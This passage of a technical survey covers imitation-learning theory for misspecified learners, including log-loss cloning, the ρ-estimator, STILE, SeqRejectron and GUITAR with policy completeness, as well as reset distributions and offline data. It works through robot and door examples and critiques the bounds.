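| Log-loss cloning with smoothing | H | The expert's action probabilities |
| Any method that fits each step in turn | At least H in the worst case | Depends on the method |
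| Fitting K steps at a time | H/K | Two actions, a simple policy class and a very long running time |
| ρ-estimator | Constant | An impractical search over pairs of policies |

Rohatgi and colleagues prove the lower bound for log loss with an example from text generation, where each action adds one token to the text. The expert writes the letter "b" 100 times in response to a rare type of prompt (0.1% of prompts) and "a" 100 times in response to all others. The class contains two models. Model A matches the expert except on the rare prompts, where it chooses each letter by a coin flip. Model B matches the expert on the rare prompts, but on another 6.9% of prompts it gets the first letter wrong one time in five.

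Model A fails on about 0.1% of prompts and model B on about 1.4%, but cloning selects model B because its average log loss is lower. Model A's log loss on a rare prompt is 100 × log 2, or about 69, which averages to 0.069 over all prompts, compared with 0.015 for model B. More data makes this choice more certain. If model A never wrote "b", a single rare prompt would make its loss infinite, and cloning would select model B even if model B failed far more often. The factor therefore has no upper limit.

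*Smoothing* prevents infinite losses by mixing a tiny share λ of the expert's probability into the learner's before taking the logarithm. With λ = 1/(H²n), H = 100 and n = 1,000, no step can add more than about 16 to the loss. Smoothing requires the expert's probability for each recorded action, which is available when a small language model imitates a large one but not when the expert is human.

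When ordinary log loss achieves the best rate of learning from data, its factor also grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Rohatgi and colleagues remove this dependence by training several policies on separate parts of the data and choosing among them with a more robust test.

That test is the ρ-estimator, which they adapted from statistics. To compare policy π with a rival π′ on one demonstration, it computes the ratio x of the probabilities they give to the expert's actions, and scores π by

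τ(x) = (1 − √x) / (1 + √x).

A positive score favors the rival. The score lies between −1 and 1, so one surprising episode cannot outweigh all the others. In the comparison of model A with model B, the rare prompts add about 0.001 to A's average score and the prompts that B gets wrong subtract about 0.004, so the ρ-estimator correctly chooses model A.

For a whole class, the ρ-estimator picks the policy whose strongest rival has the smallest advantage. Its factor is a constant independent of the horizon. It needs only demonstrations, because the transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio. The difficulty is computational, because every candidate requires a search for its strongest rival and each score depends on a product of H ratios. Choosing among a handful of trained policies is easy, but searching all settings of a neural network's weights is impractical.

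### Fitting one step at a time

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in general, a better loss for each step cannot achieve the same constant factor. Their theorem covers any method that chooses the policy for step h using only the expert's behavior up to step h and the learner's own earlier choices. It holds even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the environment. Such a method cannot account for a limitation that appears only at a later step. MMDP did so in the three-row example by training the later policies first. The theorem also covers Forward, a relative of DAgger that queries the expert and trains a separate policy for each step in order.

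An important weakness of the worst-case example is that the best policy's trajectory error is only 2⁻ᴴ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 steps. Multiplying an error that small by 100 makes no practical difference. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether the same barrier exists when the unavoidable error is large enough to matter, and whether interactive methods outside the theorem's definition can get past it.

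The next result concerns computing time for a simple class of text models, in which the probability of each token depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Log-loss training is efficient for this class and, with the cross-validation step above, achieves a factor of order H. No polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant factor if a standard problem in cryptography is hard. The problem is to find a hidden set of bits from many reports, some of them wrong, of whether the bits' sum is odd or even. The proof also rules out some slowly growing factors, but not √H. It does not apply if the learner has the expert's probabilities.

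More computation can lower the factor, at least when there are only two tokens. The method divides an episode into chunks of K steps and fits each chunk with a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator. Each chunk has a constant factor, and combining H/K chunks gives a factor of order H/K. For H = 1,000 and K = 10, that is about 100 instead of 1,000. But the exponent of the running time grows roughly as K², so even K = 10 would take far too long in practice. Predicting several steps together may still be useful if each chunk can be fit with less computation.

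### A tournament between policies

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues measure the smallest possible error differently. Instead of whole episodes, they compare how often each policy visits a state and takes a particular action there. Their algorithm, STILE (Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning), assumes that the learner knows the environment's dynamics and can therefore calculate these frequencies for every policy. It works as follows:

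1. For every pair of policies, find the function of states and actions, with values between −1 and 1, whose averages under the two policies differ most.
2. Calculate the average of each such function under every policy and in the expert's demonstrations.
3. Choose the policy whose largest difference from the demonstrations is smallest.

Let Δ be the sum of the absolute differences between the expert's frequencies and those of the closest policy in the class. Δ is 0 for a perfect match and 2 if the two have nothing in common. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues state their result for discounted rewards. With H as the effective horizon and N recorded state-action pairs, it is

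J(expert) − J(π) ≤ 3HΔ + a term of order H · √( log(|Π|/δ)/N ).

The factor of 3 comes from the triangle inequality. With unlimited data, the policy closest to the expert differs from the demonstrations by at most Δ on every test function. So does the winner, because it is the policy whose largest difference is smallest. The two policies therefore differ from each other by at most 2Δ on the test function that best separates them. Since the closest policy is Δ away from the expert, the winner is within 3Δ of the expert.

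STILE uses demonstrations efficiently, but it compares policies in pairs. A class of a million policies has about 500 billion pairs, and neural networks have far more than a million possible settings. STILE also requires known dynamics, while the ρ-estimator does not, because its probability ratios do not depend on them.

The tournament can still choose the better policy where cloning fails. In the two-policy example from the beginning, cloning preferred the policy that leaves the path at step 1 to the one that makes five minor slips. If the second policy rejoins the path within a step after each slip, its distance from the expert is at most about 0.2. The first policy's distance is 2 because it spends the whole episode off the expert's path, so STILE chooses the second.

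### When the expert's values give no direction

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, proved that even very detailed help from the expert can be insufficient for a misspecified learner to find a good policy. In the version that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues restate, the learner observes the rewards, may ask for the expert's action value Q(s, a) at any state and action, and may use a simulator that can try any action in any state. The total reward is at most 1. For every horizon H and every number M up to 2ᴴ, there is a class of M policies, with an expert outside it, for which any algorithm that reliably comes within 1/4 of the best policy in the class needs on the order of M queries to the expert or to the simulator.

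A simple example shows how the expert's values can be useless. A robot makes 30 left or right turns and arrives at one of about a billion doors. One door opens with a push and the rest open with a pull, and the only reward is 1 for opening a door. The expert knows how to open every door. Each policy in the learner's class goes to one particular door and always pushes, so it earns the reward only if it goes to the door that opens with a push.

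At every turn, left and right both have a value of 1 under the expert, because the expert would open whichever door it reached. The values are informative only at the doors, and only about one door at a time. A simulator that can place the robot at any door also provides information about only one door at a time. The learner may therefore have to check hundreds of millions of doors, even though one of its policies earns the full reward.

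The lower bound also applies when the expert gives only its action in each state, as in DAgger, because actions are less informative than values. It applies to a fixed set of demonstrations too, which is less informative still. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude that IRL cannot guarantee a polynomial number of interactions for every misspecified problem. An efficient guarantee needs an assumption about the problem, such as their proposed version of policy completeness.

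Not every large class is this difficult. Jia and colleagues introduce the *spanning capacity*, the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in the class can reach at any one step of a deterministic environment. They show that, with a simulator, this number largely determines how many samples a learner needs to find a nearly best policy. The class in the door example has a spanning capacity of at least a billion. By contrast, a class can contain any number of policies that each press a button in only one state. Each episode then contains at most one press, and a learner can find a nearly best policy with on the order of H³/ε² episodes, where ε is the allowed shortfall.

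### Whether imitation requires interaction

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues write that a misspecified learner must interact with the environment to find out which mistakes are serious. Rohatgi and colleagues obtain a constant factor without interaction. The two papers use different measures of success, which explains the apparent conflict.

Trajectory error is the same whether an episode contains one harmless departure from the expert or a fatal one. Both policies in the path example depart from the expert in every episode, so both have a trajectory error of 2. The ρ-estimator's guarantee therefore allows either policy, although one loses 5 and the other 100. To tell them apart, the learner has to know where its actions lead, which it can learn by interacting with the environment or calculate from known dynamics, as STILE does.

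Knowing the dynamics may still not be enough to find the policy with the highest reward. In the door example, suppose the expert always goes to the same door and pulls it open. The policy closest to the expert walks to that door and pushes. It matches the expert at 30 of 31 steps, so STILE would choose it, but it earns no reward. The policy that earns the full reward takes a different route, so it looks like a worse imitation. This is consistent with STILE's guarantee, because multiplying even a small distance by 3H gives a bound larger than the total reward.

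A constant factor on the best policy's error can also hide the effect of the horizon H, because that error may itself grow with H. Song and colleagues prove this with an environment that moves to a random new state at every step and a sensor that gives a wrong reading with probability δ. Earlier observations contain no information about the current state, so a longer memory does not help. Even the best policy's episodes differ from the expert's with a probability of order δH, up to a maximum. For δ = 0.0001 and H = 100, the probability is about 1%. If each such episode can lose the whole reward of 100, the expected loss is about 1, which is δH².

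Whether the error grows depends partly on the environment. If the robot's movements are fully predictable, each new observation helps to pin down its state, and no randomness blurs it again. Song and colleagues prove that a learner that remembers the whole episode then has a total error of order δ, however long the episode. A learner with only the last L observations may have an additional error of up to

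2H√S · (8δ)^(L/2),

where S is the number of states. With H = 100, S = 100 and δ = 0.001, this bound is above 1 for three observations, so it guarantees nothing, but it falls to 0.001 for six. More memory can therefore turn a badly misspecified problem into a nearly realizable one. It gave no such benefit in their tests with random motor noise, where DAgger did no better with four observations than with two.

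Another way to reduce misspecification is to choose an expert that is easier to copy. If the expert takes similar actions in similar states, a learner that confuses those states makes smaller mistakes. Song and colleagues encouraged this by adding motor noise while training the expert. They used DAgger to imitate several experts in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise produced better learners than the expert trained at 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. The benefit disappeared when the environment had no noise.

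*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* reviews a further result that guarantees for offline imitation, where the learner has only demonstrations, must depend on a coverage coefficient if the class does not contain the expert. The demonstrations may include little data from the states that a misspecified learner reaches, and a better training objective cannot supply that data.

### Stopping when the demonstrations run out

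*Learning When to Stop* studies a learner that can stop to avoid a serious mistake. Its training and test environments behave differently, as when a car trained on dry roads is driven in a blizzard. The learner has the expert's states and actions from the training environment, but only the expert's states from the test environment. It should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it should do about as well as the expert until it stops.

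The algorithm, SeqRejectron, is easiest to describe when policies are deterministic and the class contains the expert. It first finds the policies that agree with every demonstration and chooses one of them to act. It then selects a small group of the others as *validators*. The learner follows the chosen policy and stops at the first step where any validator would take a different action.

A small group is enough because, if K validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution over policies, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy. The chance that the challenger disagrees before all the validators is therefore at most 1/(K + 1), or 1% with 99 validators. A game-theoretic argument extends this to a way of choosing validators that works against every policy consistent with the demonstrations. The expert is one of these policies, so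 the learner usually stops before it would depart from the expert.

If the total cost of an episode is at most 1, reaching an error of ε requires on the order of log|Π|/ε² demonstrations, regardless of the horizon H. Deciding separately at each step whether to stop would require about H² times as many. For a million policies, ε = 0.1 and H = 100, this means about 1,400 demonstrations compared with 14 million, ignoring constants.

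Under misspecification, the class may contain no policy that agrees with all the demonstrations. The algorithm then penalizes disagreements instead of excluding every policy that disagrees, and its guarantees worsen gradually as misspecification increases. These guarantees again depend on the horizon, because the paper's measure of misspecification counts a departure from the expert anywhere in an episode, and longer episodes give the best policy more chances to depart. Validators also cannot reveal a mistake that every policy in the class makes, because the policies all agree on the wrong action.

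The guarantee includes the learner's and the expert's costs only until the learner stops, so stopping carries no penalty. That is reasonable for a car that can pull over safely. But a robot that earns a reward for each step along a narrow path would lose the rest of its reward by stopping, and a robot in the middle of a jump cannot stop.

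## 2025: When expert resets work without a representable expert

To get around the lower bound of Jia and colleagues, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues extended policy completeness, the assumption behind PSDP's guarantee, to tasks where the learner does not know the reward. They then proved a bound for IRL with expert resets that holds even if the expert lies outside the policy class.

They describe the bound's misspecification term as linear in the horizon, whereas the 2023 bound for expert resets was quadratic. However, the two bounds measure error in different units, which accounts for much of the apparent improvement.

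### What the policy class cannot improve

Unlike realizability, which concerns actions, policy completeness concerns reward. It compares how much the current policy could gain from a better action with how much of that gain the class can deliver. For a current policy π and a reward function r, the policy completeness error is

ε(π, r) = E( maxₐ A(s, a) ) − max over π′ in Π of E( A(s, π′(s)) ).

E is the average over the expert's states, weighting every step of the episode equally, and A is the advantage under r. The first average uses the best action in each state, even if no policy in the class can take it, while the second uses the best single policy in the class. This quantity is the error κ from PSDP's theory, with the expert's states as the reset distribution and a learned reward in place of the true one.

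Suppose a robot's sensor cannot distinguish two spots on the expert's route, each making up half of the expert's states. The current policy turns left or right at random. Under a reward for staying on the path, turning left has an advantage of +4 at one spot and −1 at the other, while turning right has −4 and +1. Choosing the best action at each spot gains (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on average. The robot must treat both spots alike, so its best option is always turning left, which gains (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. The policy completeness error is the difference between these gains, which is 1.

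The same limitation can cause a larger error under a different reward. Suppose the reward is for speed, and at each spot the better turn gains 3 and the worse one loses 3. Left is still better at one spot and right at the other. The best actions gain 3 on average, but always turning the same way averages 0, so the error is 3.

Both the reward and the policy change from round to round in IRL, and nobody knows in advance which pairs will come up. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore take the worst case and call it the reward-agnostic policy completeness error:

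ε_Π = max over π in Π and r in R of ε(π, r).

A policy class can have ε_Π = 0 without containing the expert. If the expert always sets off with the left foot and the learner can only set off with the right, they disagree at the first step of every episode. This disagreement adds nothing to ε_Π as long as no candidate reward depends on the foot. Adding a reward for setting off with the left foot would make ε_Π positive. Enlarging the reward class can therefore raise ε_Π but never lower it, though the class must contain the true reward.

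### GUITAR, step by step

The algorithm is GUITAR, short for "Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets". It starts from any policy in the class, and each round has these steps:

1. Run the latest policy from the ordinary start. For each candidate reward, compare the learner's average per step with the expert's average in the demonstrations.
2. Shift the reward toward the candidates that show the largest gaps, but stay close to the previous round's reward.
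3. Run PSDP on the new reward, from the last step back to the first, with states from the reset distribution.

After the last round, GUITAR returns the sequence of H policies that had the lowest validation error.

The reward update is a no-regret method called online mirror descent. For a finite set of candidate rewards, it keeps a weight on each one and multiplies that weight by the exponential of the step size times the candidate's gap. If two candidates start with equal weights and have gaps of 0.3 and 0.1 per step, a step size of 1 gives them normalized weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The new reward is the weighted average of the two.

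When it resets to expert states, GUITAR is close to the version of MMDP that runs PSDP to completion on each reward. In a 2024 workshop version of the work, *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, the same four researchers still called it MMDP-SR, for "sub-optimal reset". They added to MMDP the option of resetting to other data and an analysis that does not require a realizable expert.

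That analysis applies to PSDP. In practice, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest updating the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, such as soft actor-critic, and the reward with a few gradient steps. Their experiments compare reset distributions in this setup but do not estimate ε_Π.

### The guarantee

The main theorem assumes that the true reward is in R and that demonstrations are unlimited, so the learner knows exactly how often the expert visits each state. If π̄ is again the random mixture of the policies from all n rounds, then

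J(expert) − J(π̄) ≤ Hε_Π + H²ε + H√( ln|R| / n ).

The misspecification term, Hε_Π, depends only on the task, the policy class and the reward class, so more training cannot reduce it. The search term, H²ε, depends on how thoroughly PSDP searches. An accuracy of ε means that switching to another policy in Π at any one step would gain at most Hε in total reward, averaged over the reset states. The reward term, H√(ln|R|/n), where |R| is the number of candidate rewards, falls as the number of rounds n grows.

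With H = 100 and 1,000 candidate rewards, the reward term is about 26 after 100 rounds and falls to 1 after about 69,000. If PSDP comes within 0.01 of the best available total reward at each step, the search term is 100 × 0.01 = 1. With ε_Π = 0.02, the misspecification term is 2, so the bound after about 69,000 rounds is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

The counting argument that Swamy and colleagues used for MMDP would require about 1.6 billion trial episodes per step to reach that accuracy with four actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over 100 steps and 69,000 rounds, that is about 10¹⁶ episodes. The formula is a loose worst case, but it shows that a polynomial guarantee can be far from practical.

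### Why the bound holds

The proof first replaces the unknown true reward with the rewards GUITAR used. This adds at most the reward term to the bound, by the argument Ren and colleagues gave for hybrid IRL.

In each round i, the performance difference lemma then expresses the gap under the chosen reward as

Σₕ Eₕ( Aₕ(s, expert's action) ),

where the averages are over the expert's states and the advantages are those of the learner's policy πᵢ. PSDP trained in exactly these states, so the proof needs no coverage coefficient.

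The next step replaces the expert's action with the best action in each state, which can only increase the sum. The proof then splits the best action's average advantage at each step into two parts:

- The best policy in Π can achieve some of it. PSDP has already searched the class, so this part is at most Hε.
- No policy in Π can achieve the rest. Averaged over the steps, this part is at most ε_Π.

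Adding both parts over H steps gives H²ε + Hε_Π. Strictly, PSDP returns a sequence of policies, so the maximum in the definition of ε_Π must cover sequences drawn from Π as well as single policies.

PSDP's older guarantee, for a known reward, limits the loss to at most CH(ε + κ), where ε is measured in total reward. Expert resets make C equal to 1 when the target is the expert. The 2025 bound has the same form, but it replaces κ with the worst case over rewards and adds a term for learning the reward.

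In the ledge example, the expert jumps a gap at the third step and the learner cannot. Policies in the class can take any available action at the fork and on the ledge, so the shortfall is 0 there and 1 at the gap, where they miss the reward for the last step. The average shortfall over the three steps is ε_Π = 1/3, and the misspecification term is 3 × 1/3 = 1. With only expert resets, the learner stays on the ledge and collects 2 where the expert collects 3, so the bound is exact. But the best policy in the class leaves the ledge in time and collects 2.6. The theorem limits the loss relative to the expert but doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the best policy in the class.

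The theorem is also about the mixture π̄, while GUITAR returns the policies from a single round. At least one round does as well as the average of all rounds under the true reward, but the learner cannot observe that reward, so validation may not pick such a round.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give differences between the expert's and learner's robot bodies as a main reason to study misspecification, but the theory covers only some of these differences. The performance difference lemma compares two policies in the same environment. The theory can therefore represent a stronger expert as one that picks actions no policy in the learner's class can produce. If the same motor command moves the two bodies differently, however, the expert's episodes come from another environment, and the proof does not apply as it stands.

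### The same error in different units

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues write that the misspecification term is linear in H and so avoids the compounding errors of behavior cloning. This depends on how ε_Π scales with H, because ε_Π counts reward over the rest of the episode. The paper bounds ε_Π by H. States late in an episode have little reward left, so the average over all steps is at most about H/2, but this bound still grows with the horizon.

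The 2023 bound, ε̄H², has the same form as the misspecification term in the 2025 bound, which is H times an average shortfall in total reward. The 2023 bound is written with H² instead of H because MMDP's training error is the shortfall in total reward divided by H.

Suppose H = 100, the expert takes the best action, and PSDP searches perfectly. Suppose also that the class misses the best action in 1% of the expert's states, whatever the reward and the current policy. The table shows both bounds for two possible losses from a miss.

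| Most that one miss can cost | ε_Π | Hε_Π | 2023 error ε̄ | ε̄H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |

If a miss adds at most 2 to the loss, both bounds give a loss of 2. If a miss can add 100, as when the learner always steps off the path at step 1, both bounds allow the maximum possible loss.

The improvement from quadratic to linear therefore depends on ε_Π staying constant as H grows. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues state this assumption as ε_Π = O(1) and call it approximate policy completeness. In the workshop version, they also note that in the worst case ε_Π equals H and the errors compound quadratically again.

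The example of a walking robot illustrates when the assumption holds. Every policy in the class steps off the path with a probability of at least 1% at each step, and the only candidate reward is 1 for each step on the path. In one version of the task, a robot that steps off the path can never return. In the other, every policy returns to the path on the next step, so the robot loses only one step's reward each time it steps off.

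| H | ε_Π, fall is final | Loss | ε_Π, robot steps back | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 37 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 901 | 0.01 | 10 |

The losses are for the best policy in the class and equal Hε_Π in every row. When the robot steps back, ε_Π is constant and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon. When a fall is final, ε_Π grows sevenfold between 10 and 100 steps, and the loss grows about seventyfold. It levels off at longer horizons only because it is already close to its maximum.

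A constant ε_Π is also not enough to make the bound informative. The total reward is at most H, so the term Hε_Π makes the bound vacuous once ε_Π reaches 1. The paper's suggestion to set PSDP's accuracy to ε = 1/H has the same problem, because the search term becomes linear in H but equals H, the entire reward. The guarantee is useful only if both average shortfalls are well below the reward for one step.

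Even an ε_Π far below 1 can be too large if rewards are rare. In the door example, the expert makes 30 turns and pulls a door open, while every policy in the learner's class pushes. The class falls short by 1 at the last of 31 steps, so ε_Π is at least 1/31, or about 0.03. Multiplying by 31 gives at least 1, the task's entire reward. A smaller value would contradict the lower bound of Jia and colleagues.

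The theorem is most informative when a single mistake reduces the return only slightly. If the policy class misses the best action in a fraction q of the expert's states and each miss reduces the return by at most u, then ε_Π is at most qu and the misspecification term is at most quH. DAgger's bound has the same form, but its u bounds the reduction when the *expert* takes over after a mistake, whereas here the learner has to continue by itself. GUITAR's advantage is that it never needs to query the expert.

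### A class that contains the expert can still have a large error

The proof implies that ε_Π need not be small even when the policy class contains the expert. This is an inference from the definitions, and the paper does not state it.

Suppose the class contains a single policy, which walks exactly as the expert does. One candidate reward is for speed and gives 0.5 for a walking step and 1 for a running step. Running for one step and then walking again would gain 0.5 in any state, but no policy in the class runs. So ε_Π is at least 0.5, and for H = 100 the misspecification term is at least 50, even though the learner copies the expert perfectly and loses nothing.

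The slack enters where the proof replaces the expert's action with the best action. The workshop version explains the choice: the expert may not be optimal under a reward learned partway through training, so the definition takes the maximum over all actions. But the learner only has to keep up with the expert, and the performance difference lemma already contains the expert's action. If the proof kept that action, the shortfall would be the amount by which the expert's actions outscore the best policy in the class:

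E( A(s, expert's action) ) − max over π′ in Π of E( A(s, π′(s)) ).

If the class contains the expert, this is never positive, because the expert is one of the policies in the maximum. The misspecification term then disappears, leaving the search and reward terms. If the class does not contain the expert, the revised error is never larger than the published one, and it is smaller whenever the expert's actions are not the best under the learned reward.

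GUITAR's search term, H²ε, is quadratic, like the bounds for the 2023 algorithms MMDP and NRMM, and a more thorough search shrinks it just as it shrinks MMDP's ε̄. The workshop version cites those earlier bounds to argue that realizability alone does not prevent compounding errors, since both algorithms assume it. But for a realizable expert, policy completeness adds nothing that a more accurate search could not already achieve. It helps in the misspecified case, where it separates the error that search can remove from the error that will remain.

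The walking example also shows that a small ε_Π is not necessary for good imitation. In a later draft of the workshop paper, the researchers call the condition sufficient. They add that it is still an open question whether ordinary policy completeness is necessary for policy-gradient methods with a known reward.

### When demonstrations are limited

With only N recorded state-action pairs, the demonstrations give an imperfect picture of where the expert goes and how much reward it collects. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues extend the theorem to this case. For expert resets, a perfect PSDP search and a failure probability of δ, their bound is, ignoring constants,

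Hε_Π( 1 + √( ln(|Π||R|/δ) / N ) ) + H√( ln(|R|/δ) / N ) + H√( ln|R| / n ).

The middle term is the error in estimating the expert's average reward. It is about 3 with H = 100, 1,000 candidate rewards, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 recorded pairs (100 full demonstrations). The calculation treats the pairs as independent, although neighboring steps of one demonstration are usually similar.

The factor that multiplies ε_Π relies on an invalid step. The proof shows that the best action's advantage averages at most ε_Π over the recorded states, but then uses ε_Π as a limit for every state, which does not follow. For example, if the best action gains 100 in 1% of states and nothing elsewhere, the average gain is 1, but the gain in those states is 100 times that.

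Without that step, the advantage in a single state can be as large as H. The statistical inequality used in the proof then adds a term of order

H²√( ln(|Π||R|/δ) / N )

in place of the small correction to ε_Π. More demonstrations still reduce it, and an inequality that accounts for how rarely large advantages occur would give a smaller term. But the published argument does not establish that the error from limited data is linear in the horizon. The theorem for unlimited demonstrations does not use this step, so the problem does not affect it.

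### Recovering from mistakes

In slides for their conference talk, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues present the theorem as showing that local search is sufficient for learning to recover from mistakes. But the paper lists a limitation, shared with the 2023 paper, NRPI and PSDP, that its analysis does not consider whether any policy can recover. For example, approximate policy completeness does not capture the fact that no policy can recover from a single mistake at a cliff.

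The error ε_Π reflects how much a fall hurts performance, as the table for the walking robot showed, but the condition doesn't capture why a fall hurts a little or a lot. It averages over the states the expert visits, and an expert that never falls never visits the ditch beside the path. Two tasks can therefore have the same ε_Π even if a policy from the class can avoid nearly all mistakes in one, while in the other it makes many but quickly corrects them.

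The same gap affects training. When PSDP resets only to expert states, it never chooses a policy for how well it performs in the ditch. Later policies run there during trial episodes, so the learner finds out how bad each fall is and can avoid the worse ones, but it isn't guaranteed to learn to climb out. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in PSDP's place can do better because it also trains on the states that follow each reset.

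Taking the worst case over all policies makes the condition stricter than necessary. Suppose the class for the second walking task also contained a policy that slips at 1% of steps and then stays in the ditch. Then ε_Π at H = 100 would rise from 0.01 to 0.37, even if GUITAR never trained such a policy. The proof uses only the errors for the policies and rewards that arise during training, so their average could replace ε_Π in the bound, although nobody can calculate that average in advance.

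Espinosa-Dice and colleagues would like a condition that combines completeness with recoverability, as in DAgger's analysis. This is difficult because recoverability concerns states the learner reaches through its own mistakes, while their completeness condition concerns states the expert reaches. They also question whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure for a misspecified learner, which may be unable to make the same corrections.

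The bound in Swamy's 2026 thesis is a step toward such a condition, because it measures recovery by an intermediate policy instead of the expert. But it does not show that search from expert states will find the best policy in the class. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, by Choudhury and Swamy with Jain, Mohta and colleagues, also addresses recovery, but from the practical side, by having a robot learn to search for a way back after a mistake.

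## 2025: Which states to reset to

In the ledge example, the learner collected a reward of 2 with expert resets, although its class contained a policy worth 2.6. The search was perfect and the demonstrations were unlimited, so the reset states caused the shortfall. GUITAR accepts any reset distribution, and for a misspecified learner Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend the states that the best policy in the learner's own class would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so they suggest approximating its states with other data.

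### How expert states can mislead a weaker learner

The learner cannot reach some expert states. A humanoid robot reset to the middle of a backflip may learn to land it, but if the robot can't jump high enough, it will never reach that state on its own. The learner can reach other states, such as the gap in the ledge, but cannot continue from them as the expert would. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that brings a peg close to a hole but fails to insert it because it lacks a person's sense of touch.

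Practicing in states the learner cannot reach wastes computing time at best, and it can make the learner worse in the states it does reach. Suppose a humanoid robot learns to score in basketball from an expert who dunks. The robot cannot jump to the rim, so it needs to toss the ball up from below. Its camera shows nearly the same view at the rim and below it, so its policy must make the same motion in both places. Pushing the ball down scores 1 at the rim and 0 from below, while tossing it up scores 0 at the rim and 0.9 from below. If half the reset states are at the rim, pushing down averages 0.5 and tossing up averages 0.45. PSDP therefore chooses pushing down, and the robot never scores because it is always below the rim.

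More training episodes would only confirm this choice. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* gives a two-step construction in which PSDP fails for the same reason, even though the policy class contains an optimal policy. The paper calls a reset distribution that includes unreachable states "somewhat unnatural", but demonstrations from an expert stronger than the learner naturally provide one.

### Competing with a policy the learner can carry out

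The reset distribution determines which policies the learner competes against. PSDP's guarantee applies to policies in the class whose states the reset distribution covers, and expert resets may cover none of the good ones. Let π_best be the best realizable policy, the one in Π with the smallest gap to the expert under the worst-case reward. If the learner resets to exactly the states π_best visits, with unlimited demonstrations and a negligible error in learning the reward, then

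J(expert) − J(π̄) ≤ ( J(expert) − J(π_best) ) + H²ε.

As before, π̄ is the mixture of policies from all rounds and ε is the accuracy of PSDP's search. The first term is the unavoidable loss due to the learner's limits. The second bounds how far the learner falls short of π_best. By the performance difference lemma, that shortfall is a sum of advantages averaged over π_best's states, the states PSDP trained on. Strictly, the first term should be the gap under the worst-case reward, because the reward changes from round to round.

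This bound does not include the policy completeness error ε_Π. The bound for expert resets included it because the expert's action might be better than anything in the class. π_best is in the class by definition, so PSDP has already considered its actions. In the ledge example, resetting to π_best's states means the learner practices at the fork, on the ledge and then on the gravel road. It finds the route worth 2.6, and its loss of 0.4 equals the first term of the bound.

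Like PSDP's original guarantee, this one assumes that someone can supply the right states. In the door example, one door in about a billion opens with a push, and the learner can only push. Resetting to the states π_best visits would put the learner on the way to that door, so PSDP would have to compare only a few actions at each of 31 steps. But whoever supplied those states would already have to know which door opens with a push. If the reset states came from a robot that turned left or right at random, the coverage coefficient for π_best would be about a billion.

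When coverage is only good, the learner also needs policy completeness again, as PSDP does with a known reward. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* shows one way to avoid this requirement when the learner observes its rewards and a small number of hidden situations generate all the observations, as when many camera images show the same few places. Its algorithm, PLHR, can start from a given reset distribution and can also return to any state it has already seen. Neither ability is enough by itself in general, but with both, and a reset distribution that meets a stricter coverage condition, PLHR comes close to the best policy in the class after a polynomial number of episodes, without policy completeness.

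### Adding offline data to the reset distribution

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest looking for π_best's states in *offline data*, meaning existing recordings such as mediocre demonstrations on the learner's own robot or an operator playing with it. As Swamy and colleagues had suggested in 2023, GUITAR uses this data only for starting states, because a reward chooser trained on it would learn to reward mediocre behavior.

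Suppose there are N state-action pairs from the expert and M from the offline policy, and each reset picks one of the N + M states at random. Let ε_mix be the policy completeness error averaged over this mixture. The coverage coefficient C_B measures how well the offline policy's states cover the expert's. For a perfect PSDP search and a failure probability of δ, the bound is, ignoring constants,

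H · min( ε_mix( 1 + √(K/N) ), C_B · ε_mix( 1 + √(K/(N + M)) ) ) + H√( ln(|R|/δ) / N ) + H√( ln|R| / n ),

where K = ln(|Π||R|/δ) and n is the number of rounds. The first entry in the minimum ignores the offline data. The second benefits from the larger sample but multiplies the error by C_B, which Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compare to an exchange rate. If the offline data come from the expert, C_B is 1, and each offline state is worth as much as an expert state. If the offline policy visits some important state a tenth as often as the expert does, C_B is at least 10.

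One example has H = 100, a million policies, 1,000 candidate rewards, δ = 0.05, ε_mix = 0.02, 100 expert pairs (one full demonstration) and 10,000 offline pairs. If C_B = 1.2, the offline data reduce the first term from about 3.0 to 2.5. The second term, which measures how well the expert's average reward can be estimated from the demonstrations, stays at about 31 because the offline data contain no information about the expert.

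Two steps in the proof need repair. The factors 1 + √(K/N) and 1 + √(K/(N + M)) rely on the same invalid step as the bound for expert resets with limited demonstrations. The first entry is supposed to ensure that useless offline data do no harm, but its derivation adds the averages over the two datasets without weighting them by size. Restoring the weights multiplies the first entry by (N + M)/N, which is 101 in this example. So a large, irrelevant dataset can weaken the guarantee by crowding out the expert's states.

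### What the corollary compares

From this bound, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues derive a corollary about when offline data help. The condition is that the second entry in the minimum is smaller than the first:

C_B · ε_mix( 1 + √(K/(N + M)) ) < ε_mix( 1 + √(K/N) ).

Both sides of the condition are upper bounds on the loss. When the condition holds, the guarantee improves, but the learner's actual loss may rise or fall.

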